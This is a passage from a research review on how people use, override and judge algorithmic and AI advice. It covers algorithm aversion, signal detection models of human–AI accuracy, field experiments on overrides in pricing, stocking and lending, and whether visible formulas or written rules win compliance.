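Participants saw the advice only when it contradicted their first answer, which happened 2,669 times. They switched to the model's answer in 45% of these cases, and neither the selection method nor having a choice made a significant difference. The estimates are imprecise, so people might have followed the expert's version up to about 11 percentage points more often than the algorithm's. But the results show nothing like the clear order of their stated preferences.

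The kind of task did affect how often participants took the model's advice, and they took it least where it was most useful. When the model disagreed with them about patients, it was right 53% of the time, and they switched to its answer in 54% of cases. When it disagreed about football, it was right 69% of the time, but they switched in only 38%. Participants got no feedback and didn't know the model's accuracy, so they may have relied on their own confidence instead. A participant who was 20 points more confident on a 100-point scale was about 10 percentage points less likely to switch.

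This experiment compared versions of a model and had no human adviser, but the same gap appears when people compare humans with algorithms. Kornowicz and Thommes cite an experiment by Rabinovitch and colleagues in which participants said they preferred a human adviser but then used both advisers' advice equally. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice...*, similarly report that knowing which kind of adviser people preferred did not help predict whether or how they would use the advice. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that people revised their forecasts about half the time whether the advice came from human experts, an algorithm or both, although they said they preferred the combination when asked directly.

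The syntheses disagree on whether people favour AI more in their attitudes or in their behaviour. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less aversion in studies that measured behaviour (−0.14) than in the rest (−0.23), but the difference could be due to chance. They also argue that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. Effects were smaller in studies with real incentives, though not significantly, but the few field experiments showed slightly more aversion than other studies (−0.25 compared with −0.21). An organisation that wants to know how its staff will use a model will learn more from watching them work with it than from surveying their attitudes.

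### Does the framework predict anything?

One objection to the Capability–Personalization Framework is that it may fit results after the fact. If people choose the AI, we can say they thought it more capable, and if they don't, we can usually say plausibly that they doubted its ability or wanted personal treatment. In the matchmaking study by Logg and colleagues, for example, predicting whom someone will find attractive seems to call for personal treatment, but a defender of the framework could reply that participants were forecasting a stranger's reaction and needed no such treatment themselves.

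Perceived capability is also very close to what the framework is meant to explain. Many of the pooled studies measured trust or expected performance, and saying that an algorithm is more capable is almost the same as saying that one trusts it more. The capability ratings came from coders rather than participants, and the studies were published between 2000 and 2022, so the ratings may not match what participants believed AI could do at the time.

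Qin and colleagues can partly answer the objection that any two plausible dimensions could be made to fit. The coders rated settings, and the pattern survived when the researchers moved the cutoff to the median and when they dropped lower-quality studies. Ratings of logic and emotion did not fit as well, although capability still accounted for most of the difference when paired with emotion. The averages were 0.07 and 0.18 where AI seemed capable, and about −0.5 where it did not. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, also identifies capability as one of the characteristics that affect acceptance. Jackson Lu, one of the framework's creators, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that he does not claim its two dimensions are the only ones that matter.

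Antoniou's model suggests a way to separate beliefs about ability from plain dislike. An evaluator starts with an expectation of how good answers from a source usually are, then sees some evidence about one particular answer. The evaluator's estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimated quality = (1 − k) × expectation + k × evidence

where k rises from 0 towards 1 as the evidence becomes more precise. Say someone expects 60 out of 100 from economists and 50 from chatbots, and the evidence puts an answer at 70. With k = 0.5, the estimates are 65 and 60. With k = 0.9, they are 69 and 68, and the gap has almost closed. But if the person simply dislikes using chatbots, and that dislike is worth five points, better evidence about the answer won't reduce it. Antoniou found no aversion, so there was nothing to attribute to either source, but the method would work wherever aversion does appear.

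In a stronger test of the framework, researchers would ask people to rate capability and the need for personal treatment before the experiment, and publish a prediction for each task. They would then change the two beliefs separately and measure what people do with real advice. Castelo and colleagues changed how objective a task seemed, and Longoni and colleagues changed how personal the care seemed, but neither group varied capability and personal treatment independently. The most informative case would be a task that people consider personal and an AI they already believe is better at it. If further evidence of the AI's ability were enough to make most people choose it, they would be trading personal treatment against accuracy, as Longoni and colleagues argue, and the framework's rule that both conditions must hold would be wrong.

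## The view that people override in the wrong cases

Two managers might each reject a quarter of an algorithm's recommendations. If one mostly rejects the bad ones and the other rejects at random, they trust the algorithm equally, but only the selective manager is likely to improve on it. Many researchers therefore think that people's average trust matters less than whether they can tell good advice from bad. If they are right, making people more willing to follow an algorithm may do little for accuracy, because people will override it less often but still in the wrong cases.

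### The same weight in every case

The usual reason for letting people override an algorithm is that they may have private information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people use this information badly because they treat every case alike. They call the habit naive advice weighting:

final = w × algorithm + (1 − w) × own

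Here w is the weight on advice, and it stays the same whether or not the person knows something valuable that the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas next week, the manager expects 140, and the weight on the algorithm's forecast, w, is 0.6. The final forecast is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 140 = 116. If the manager expects 140 because a local hotel has ordered 40 umbrellas, and the algorithm has no record of the order, the forecast should be 140, so 116 is too low. If the manager has only looked at the same sales figures and feels optimistic, the forecast should stay near 100, so 116 is too high.

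A different constant weight wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose these two situations keep recurring, and the manager has decisive private information 40% of the time. The constant weight with the smallest average squared error is w = 0.6, which makes the forecast 24 too low in those weeks and 16 too high in the others, an average miss of about 19. A manager who ignored the algorithm when they had private information and copied its forecast otherwise would never miss. Their average weight on advice would also be 0.6, so an experimenter who reported only the average could not tell the two managers apart.

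Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%.

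In a second experiment, the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This helped people judge when to depart from it and reduced prediction error by 25%. A manager who knows that the algorithm uses past sales and the weather forecast can see that its figure leaves out the hotel's order, and that there is no need to raise the figure for rain because the forecast is already included. A similar list could help the duty manager in the care home. If it shows that the assistant uses only past requests and the consent list, the duty manager can see that the assistant hasn't taken into account what the resident said last week about the psychiatric notes.

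The third experiment discouraged people from averaging and encouraged them to use only their private information to decide how far to move from the algorithm's prediction. Prediction error fell by 34%. In the umbrella example, the manager would start at the algorithm's prediction of 100 and add 40 for the hotel.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* offers an explanation of why this works, based on mathematical models and on experiments with students and online workers. When a company asks a manager for a complete forecast, the manager has to process the sales history again, and people do this inconsistently. The company avoids this error if it asks only for an adjustment for what the algorithm doesn't know. The advantage disappears if the manager is perfectly consistent, and it shrinks if the manager is also erratic in judging private information. This fits Dawes's older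 finding that people are better at noticing which facts matter than at combining them.

Another method leaves the final calculation to a machine. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes eight experiments by Flicker on ordering stock. In some of them, people received private information as images or sounds. A procedure that turned people's forecasts into corrected estimates of demand did better than both the people's own orders and an algorithm working without their input.

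People can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI's recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. In the model, the AI's effect depends partly on how much its recommendation adds to what the person already knows. If a manager and an algorithm both relied on the same sales figures, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters. Failing to allow for this overlap is called correlation neglect.

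### How accurate a person and an AI are together

An overseer who must approve or reject a recommendation can't take an average. For these yes-or-no decisions, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise, and treat correct advice as the signal.

Let h be the person's accuracy alone and a the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, HR (the hit rate) is how often the person accepts correct advice, and FAR (the false alarm rate) is how often they accept wrong advice. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, and the two make mistakes independently, then

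joint accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)a·HR

The three terms cover cases where both were right, cases where the person was right and rejected wrong advice, and cases where the person was wrong and accepted correct advice. Take a person who is right 70% of the time, an AI that is right 85% of the time, HR = 0.60 and FAR = 0.30:

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 0.82

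The AI has made the person considerably more accurate, but the pair is still less accurate than the AI alone, even though the person rejects 70% of wrong advice. The AI could correct the person's mistakes in 25.5% of cases, while the person could correct the AI's in only 10.5%. So the person loses more accuracy by rejecting 40% of correct advice than they gain by rejecting wrong advice.

Suppose instead that the person can't distinguish right advice from wrong and accepts both at the same rate r. The formula then reduces to

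joint accuracy = h + r(a − h)

With these figures, if the person cannot tell when the advice is correct, accuracy rises steadily from 0.70 when they never accept the advice to a maximum of 0.85, the AI's own accuracy, when they always do. A person who could always tell would raise accuracy to about 0.955, because the pair would fail only when both were initially wrong.

Signal detection theory separates this ability from a general willingness to accept advice:

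d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The value d′ measures the ability to distinguish right advice from wrong, and is 0 for someone who can't. A positive c means a tendency to reject advice, and a negative c a tendency to accept it. The person in the example has a d′ of about 0.78 and a c of about 0.14, so they have some ability and are slightly reluctant.

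Average trust still matters in this model. Someone with the same d′ who accepted advice much more readily, taking 94% of the correct advice and 77% of the wrong advice, would reach an accuracy of almost 0.86. That is the best possible result at this d′, and it is less than one percentage point above the AI alone. Trusting this AI more would therefore improve the person's accuracy, but only a better ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice could raise it well above the AI's.

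In practice, people are often poor at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets and found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The dermatologists who seemed resistant to AI advice did worse, since they were slightly more likely to give up a correct diagnosis than to correct a wrong one. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who saw a language model's sources, were better at telling right advice from wrong.

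### Independent opinions instead of advice

If people are bad at judging advice, an organisation could avoid giving them any. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten datasets from earlier studies of skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, online reviews, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The datasets contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. For each case, they paired up people who had answered without AI and calculated what the procedure would have decided. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The improvement ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45.

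A second person who is right 70% of the time will side with the AI in 70% of the cases where the AI is right and the first person is wrong, and in 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong and the first person is right. In the formula, this means HR = 0.70 and FAR = 0.30, so joint accuracy rises from 0.82 to about 0.85. The second person needs to be good at the task but not at judging advice.

In the data, people and AI tended to fail on the same difficult cases. When the AI was right, second opinions supported it 71% of the time, twice as often as people accepted correct advice. But when the AI was wrong, second opinions rejected it only 47% of the time, while people who received its advice rejected it 80% of the time. Second opinions still produced fewer errors overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that mainly wants people to catch an AI's rare mistakes might still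 prefer to give them its advice.

The procedure also required a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A fairer test would give the advised person access to a colleague in the same share of cases, but Berger and colleagues did not make that comparison. They did find that people did slightly worse than with AI advice when the second person was one of the weaker performers.

Explaining the advice did not reliably help. Across four of the datasets, people saw some kind of explanation in 16 conditions, and the independent procedure was still more accurate in 11. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews. People alone were right about 51% of the time on that task, so the second opinion was close to chance.

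### Combinations that beat both the person and the AI

In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs that did better than the person but worse than the AI were already common. The experiments predate today's models, so they are now mainly useful as a baseline for later work.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied one possible reason with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Giving the radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. So the radiologists had useful information to add, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

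Two of the same researchers later examined how to divide the work between people and AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o to help them. When the model was confident, participants were less accurate than if they had adopted its answer. They gave its predictions about the right weight, and their main mistake was overconfidence in their own information. In the earlier radiology study, the researchers had instead attributed the mistakes to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may differ between settings.

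Accuracy was highest when the model decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the uncertain ones. This arrangement beat both people alone and full automation. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases this way, and also showing people the model's predictions for the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

People have less to add when the model is better. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used their earlier data to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. They did not test the new model with participants. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the cases, though far fewer than before, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide every case. The result might differ for a task where people have information that no model can get, which is rare in fact-checking.

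### Which overrides made money

Companies have tested overrides on real decisions, and the results seem to conflict. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a US chain that sells car parts. An algorithm used demand forecasts to set stock levels. Letting the chain's merchants change those forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with using the algorithm alone.

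According to the paper's web appendix, the experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and the top fifth of products by the previous year's earnings accounted for 97% of the net gain. Adjustments slightly reduced profit for products between the 10th and 40th percentiles of earnings. Yet among established products, merchants changed forecasts almost as often in the lower-earning half (79% of products) as in the higher-earning half (82%), although their changes were somewhat larger for the high earners.

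Adjustments also helped with growth-stage products, which have less sales history for an algorithm to learn from. The merchants' changes reduced the average squared forecast error for these products, scaled for the number of stores, from about 6.0 to 2.4. For established products, the changes made almost no difference to the error.

The appendix also explains how someone with real private information can make a forecast worse. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the change that a merchant makes. Then

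change in the variance of the error = var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

The first term is the variation that the merchant adds. The second is negative if the merchant tends to correct the algorithm's mistakes, and the adjustments improve the forecast only if it outweighs the first. Suppose an algorithm is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, equally often, and the merchant always knows which. If the merchant moves the forecast 25 units in the right direction, it ends up 15 units off on the other side, which is worse than before. At the spare-parts chain, the terms were about 2,361 and −4,130, so the merchants' corrections outweighed the variation they added.

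*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two field experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where staff made both good and bad overrides. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers, who know the fashion market, can propose a larger one. Their proposals may draw on trends that the algorithm can't detect, but each proposal applies the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can adapt to each market.

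The company could rank these proposals in advance by comparing its predicted profit margins under the manager's price and the algorithm's. The first experiment used proposals from the worse half of the ranking, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries. The company secretly blocked some of these proposals for 15 days. Where it did, prices rose by about 30%, revenue fell by 60% and profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because these products had been earning so little with the managers' discounts.

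That result doesn't mean that the managers' overrides were harmful in general. In the second experiment, Zalando covered its whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked proposals regardless of their rank for 13 days. Among the products for which managers had approved discounts, revenue fell by 38%. Profit fell by about 13%, but that drop could be due to chance. Blocking the better half of the proposals reduced profit by 32%. Blocking the worse half raised it by about 10%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

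Meehl's reply to experts who claim to have spotted a broken leg was to check whether their exceptions usually turn out well. Zalando's ranking was similar, but it used a prediction instead of each manager's past record. It could still separate overrides worth keeping from those worth blocking. Both experiments were short, though. Managers sometimes discount products to clear excess stock, and two weeks of profits may not capture the benefit.

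### Overrides in lending

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan reviewers also improved on an algorithm. The experiment varied how much information reviewers had about each applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. In all four combinations, reviewers working with the algorithm made better decisions than reviewers alone or the algorithm alone.

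In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from the relatively few cases in which reviewers corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Reviewers who simply thought differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often without improving the results.

The most useful warning sign was what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction, when the factors the algorithm highlighted did not fit together or did not suit the case. For example, the algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while highlighting their steady income and clean repayment record. Reviewers who noticed such contradictions were more likely to override the algorithm, and to be right when they did. Showing reviewers the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements more selective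 but not much more frequent. Combining the reviewers' judgment with the algorithm's mainly reduced wrongful rejections of good borrowers, without a significant rise in loans to people who later defaulted.

This may help to reconcile the loan experiment with the weak results for explanations in Berger and colleagues' datasets. An explanation helps an overseer if it looks worse when the recommendation is wrong. A highlighted list of factors can do that, because the overseer can compare it with the application. A fluent justification that looks equally good either way doesn't help the overseer identify wrong recommendations, and a plausible but misleading source can make the overseer's decisions worse, as it seems to have done for some of the physicians who abandoned correct answers.

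Other lending studies suggest when human judgment adds value. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers see an AI's recommendation before deciding. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, which is hard to record as data, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business. They added less where agency issues were greater, meaning that their interests differed more from their employer's. For instance, an officer paid a commission on every loan might override a rejection to earn the commission.

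Involving people in a decision does not necessarily improve it. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic decisions earned 10.2% more profit than human ones and led to 6.8% fewer defaults. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come from riskier or more complex ones, where we might have expected human judgment to be most useful. The experiment did not test overrides, so the underwriters might still have improved on the algorithm in a few cases.

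Even when people have private information, their inconsistency can outweigh the benefit of that information. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices. They then showed each salesperson the price from his or her model during the preparation of a quote. Profit rose, although the model included nothing the salesperson had learned from the customer. A consistent model of the expert's judgment was useful to the expert, as it was for the clinical psychologists Dawes discussed.

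Lu recommends that banks decide in advance when staff may override an algorithm and regularly review how the overrides turn out. A bank could, for example, require officers to name a fact that the model did not use or a contradiction in the model's reasons. This should help if officers usually know why they disagree, but it could also block sound hunches that they can't explain. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

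## Whether people accept a simple stated formula more readily than a learned model

An overseer can check a simple formula by hand. If the care home used a points total to flag risky requests, the duty manager could redo the sum on paper and see which fact had pushed the total over the threshold. Nobody can do that with a model trained on thousands of past requests. It isn't obvious whether being able to check the formula makes a manager who already has a different opinion more or less likely to accept it.

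One prediction is that people will feel less unsure about an algorithm if they can follow how it reaches its answer. Companies often assume that they will also use it more. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, describe an equipment manufacturer that explained a new stocking tool to its planners because it expected them to follow the tool more closely. Planners in more than 80 countries now use the tool and say they appreciate the openness, but this doesn't show that they follow its advice more often.

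The opposite prediction is that people will accept a stated formula less readily than a learned model that shows only its answer, because they can see what the formula leaves out and so can nearly always find a reason to overrule it.

Simplicity and visibility often go together, but a company can hide a three-line formula, and some learned models are fully visible. Several of the experiments below vary only simplicity or only visibility.

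### Stock decisions at Tapestry

The main field evidence for second-guessing comes from Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its product allocators decide how many of each item to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in which allocators received advice from a simple formula for some decisions and from a learned model for others. According to Brown's MIT Sloan article, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the split was half and half. The formula was a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. The learned model used patterns in 16 weeks of sales, along with information such as promotions and holidays.

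A weighted moving average takes seconds to work out. Suppose a store sold 12 handbags last week, 6 the week before and 9 the week before that, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forecast is

0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.6

An allocator who had planned to send 15 can see that the week with 6 sales lowered the figure to 9.6. If they remember a storm that week, they have a reason to ignore the figure.

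DeStefano and colleagues found that allocators accepted more of the learned model's recommendations than the formula's, and made better decisions with the model. This held where allocators felt very uncertain about demand, and where the two algorithms performed about equally well. In such cases, overruling the formula led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue. Brown gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much harm the overruling did.

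To find out why it happened, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. Both algorithms had made recommendations that contradicted the allocators' first judgment. When the formula's recommendation surprised them, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong, and often made up a story connecting the inputs to the output. They then used the story to justify overruling the formula. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because they mistakenly believe they understand the complex processes behind it. The allocators probably did understand the arithmetic, but it is much harder to know why handbags sell in one week and not the next.

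The allocators couldn't troubleshoot the learned model in this way, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. The researchers call this "social proofing". People who are unsure what to do often follow others, and these colleagues had the same kind of knowledge and experience as the allocators.

The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of colleagues' involvement and hidden workings, but we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. If colleagues had helped to build the moving average instead, allocators might have preferred it.

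The algorithms also used different data. The formula ignored promotions, so an allocator who knew about one next weekend had a good reason to raise its figure, but less reason to change the model's. The poor results suggest that most overrides were not made for such reasons, but some may have been. A cleaner experiment would give all allocators the same forecasts and divide them into four groups, varying whether the workings were visible and whether colleagues were involved.

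### Formulas that look too simple

Haubitz and colleagues kept the advice the same. They first surveyed 450 undergraduates in an operations management class. For a managerial task, 94.2% said they would want algorithmic advice, and 94.9% wanted to know how the algorithm worked.

The same class then decided which spare parts to stock under a weight limit, for 15 sets of parts. The algorithm divided each part's value, based on how often customers needed it, by its weight, and picked the parts with the highest ratios until it reached the limit. This method doesn't always find the best selection, but it did for all 15 sets. The half of the class who read an explanation of the method followed its advice less often than the half who didn't.

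The researchers suspected that the method had disappointed people. In the survey by Logg and colleagues, many people defined an algorithm as a set of equations, which suggests that they expect something fairly sophisticated. If so, explaining a complex algorithm should have the opposite effect. The researchers tested this in a preregistered laboratory experiment. Participants forecast demand for ten products, saw an algorithm's forecasts and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same algorithm forecasts, but the researchers varied whether participants learned how the algorithm worked and whether it was simple or complex. Participants gave the simple algorithm's advice less weight when it was explained, and the complex algorithm's advice more.

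*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version, refines this claim after further experiments. People's use of the advice depended on whether they thought the algorithm was complex enough for the task. Those who thought it too simple used its advice much less. Thinking it too complex made no significant difference, even though people who thought so may not have fully understood it.

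Rejecting simple methods can make people less accurate. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues explained a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm to some participants. Those who read the explanation understood the algorithm better, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

A short calculation shows why a simple method can be good enough. Suppose that demand for a product averages 1,000 units a week with a standard deviation of 300, and that each week is independent of the last. If we forecast next week's demand by averaging the past n weeks, the typical error (the root mean square) is

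300 × √(1 + 1/n)

The forecast's typical error is about 315 units with ten weeks of data and 346 with three. Even someone who knew the true average would typically be off by 300, and no neural network could do better, because next week's random variation can't be predicted. So when demand is steady, a three-week average works better than its simplicity suggests. A more complex model may have more of an advantage in real shops, where seasons and promotions also affect demand.

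### The same predictions with the workings visible or hidden

Showing people a formula doesn't always reduce their support for it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions from a model. The researchers varied whether the model used all eight facts or only two (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and whether participants could see how much each fact counted or only the predicted price. Both models were linear regressions fitted to past sales, so even the participants who couldn't see how the model worked were using one far simpler than a neural network.

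In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. A comparison group had no model. For each of the next 12 apartments, the other participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the two-fact formula were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people with the hidden eight-fact model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But on ordinary apartments they followed it about as closely as the other group followed the hidden model, even though they could see six facts that the formula ignored. Neither prediction about visible workings held for these apartments. Every group did worse than the model, but better than people who had no model.

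The researchers invented the last apartment, a one-bedroom with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, to test whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and priced the apartment at $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would have been about $800,000, which anyone who could see the formula could have worked out. Yet people who could see the model's workings corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Those who saw the two-fact formula estimated $1.48 million on average. The apartment had no real sale price, so we can't measure their error exactly, but $1.5 million was almost certainly far too much.

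The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The model's price for the strange apartment was now $150,000, and participants who could see the two-fact formula gave an average estimate of $146,000.

Two things could explain why seeing the formula made its mistake harder to catch. One possibility is that people had just guessed the model's answer, and those who could see the formula had guessed well, so they started from a number close to the mistake. Another is that the extra figures on the screen distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before seeing the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistake. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and the problem came back. It disappeared again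 when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. Guessing the model's answer therefore can't be the whole explanation, and distraction fits the results better.

In a small preliminary experiment, participants gave an estimate for an apartment, saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate before moving on to the next. Those who could see the two-fact formula made first estimates closer to the model's than the other groups did, even though they hadn't yet seen its prediction for that apartment. They seem to have learned its weights from earlier rounds. This is usually useful, because the formula was more accurate than they were. But an overseer who has learned to weigh the facts as the formula does is less likely to notice its errors, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the estimate is right.

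These results differ sharply from those at Tapestry, where seeing the workings made people resist the advice. The allocators knew their products and stores, so they could easily come up with stories about why a number was wrong. The apartment participants were members of the public, and in the three experiments described in detail they earned a flat $2.50 or less regardless of accuracy. They had less knowledge they could use to dispute the advice and less reason to try. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has run the apartment task with experienced estate agents and a bonus for accuracy.

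### Visible workings when people can refuse the model

Participants in the apartment experiments always saw the model's prediction. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can see how it works. It adapted the 2018 experiments in which Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts. The 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather and the time, for a bonus of up to £5. They knew that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average.

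The model was a generalised additive model, which learns from data but is still easy to draw:

prediction = starting value + f₁(temperature) + f₂(wind) + … + f₆(time of day)

Each f is a curve or a set of steps that converts one fact into a number of bicycles. Warm weather might add 60 and strong wind might subtract 20. About half the participants saw plots of all six functions before deciding whether to use the model.

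Of those who had to make that decision, 62 of the 97 people who saw the plots chose the model (63.9%), compared with 50 of the 83 who didn't (60.2%). With so few people, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Letting people adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a clearer effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

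A third group could change the predictions as much as they liked and didn't have to choose. The average errors, in bicycles, were:

| Control over the model's predictions | Workings visible | Workings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Unlimited | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the plots did better in all three rows, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. They also point out that participants saw the plots only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them. So the experiment doesn't support the idea that people accept a model more readily when they can see how it works, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

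### How often the model is right

Knowing how a model works is different from knowing how far to trust it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants judged from an image whether someone was over or under 21, and an AI with hidden workings told them which was more likely. To use this advice properly, they would need its likelihood ratio, which is how often the AI says "over 21" about people who are over 21, divided by how often it says so about people who aren't. Suppose these rates are 90% and 20%. The ratio is 90/20 = 4.5, so if the AI says "over 21", a participant who initially saw a 50% chance of that should raise it to 4.5/5.5, or about 82%.

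The experiment suggests that people stay close to their first opinion, and that their response to advice depends on how confident they are and whether the advice agrees with them. It had no group that could see how the advice was produced. But the coefficients in the apartment model wouldn't have given people a likelihood ratio either, since they show how a bathroom affects the predicted price, not how often that price is wrong. An overseer might learn more from a model's record on similar cases or from a list of its inputs. Listing the inputs improved forecasts in the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

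### From formulas to instructions

All of these algorithms made predictions or recommendations rather than issuing binding instructions. Brown describes Tapestry's moving average as following "explicit rules", but those rules governed the software's calculations and did not set how many handbags the allocators had to send.

Some of the second-guessing might carry over to the care home's consent rule. The duty manager can see that the rule makes no exception for emergencies and conclude that its writer never imagined an ambulance crew at the door, much as an allocator remembers the storm. But finding a gap in the rule doesn't give the manager permission to ignore it. Simplicity is also less of a weakness in a rule than in a formula. People may doubt that three weeks of sales can predict a fourth, but a consent rule doesn't predict anything, and staff need it to be simple enough to remember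 at two in the morning. So the finding that people sometimes prefer a learned model to a formula doesn't show whether they would also prefer one to an instruction.

No published experiment seems to test whether overseers follow an explicit rule, a learned model or their own view when all three openly conflict. The Tapestry experiment comes closest, because both algorithms contradicted the allocators' first judgment. But they advised on separate decisions, so allocators never had to choose between them. Researchers have mostly studied obedience to written rules separately.

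A proper test would need at least three possible answers. If the manager can only disclose a record or withhold it, at least two of the rule, the model and the manager's own judgment must agree, and a manager who withholds it might be following either the rule or their own judgment. The care home case has three answers, because the rule forbids sharing anything, the model recommends sharing the whole record and the manager would send only the list of medicines. Researchers would need to record the manager's view first, since people's own estimates can drift towards the predictions of a model they have been watching. They could then show some managers the consent rule as an instruction and others a forecast that sharing outside the consent list usually leads to a complaint. If more managers withheld the record under the instruction, the likely reason would be its authority.

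## Whether people keep to a written rule when their own judgment disagrees

Before asking whether people keep to a rule they disagree with, we need to know what they think it requires. For example, a duty manager who gives an ambulance crew a patient's list of medicines without consent may not think this breaks the consent rule, if the rule was meant to keep records away from estranged relatives and salespeople.

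### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about this for decades, often using an example from H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains that Hart thought words have a settled core of meaning and a "penumbra" of disputed cases around it. People can argue about whether a bicycle or roller skates are vehicles, but a car clearly is one, so anyone applying the rule to a car can just follow the words.

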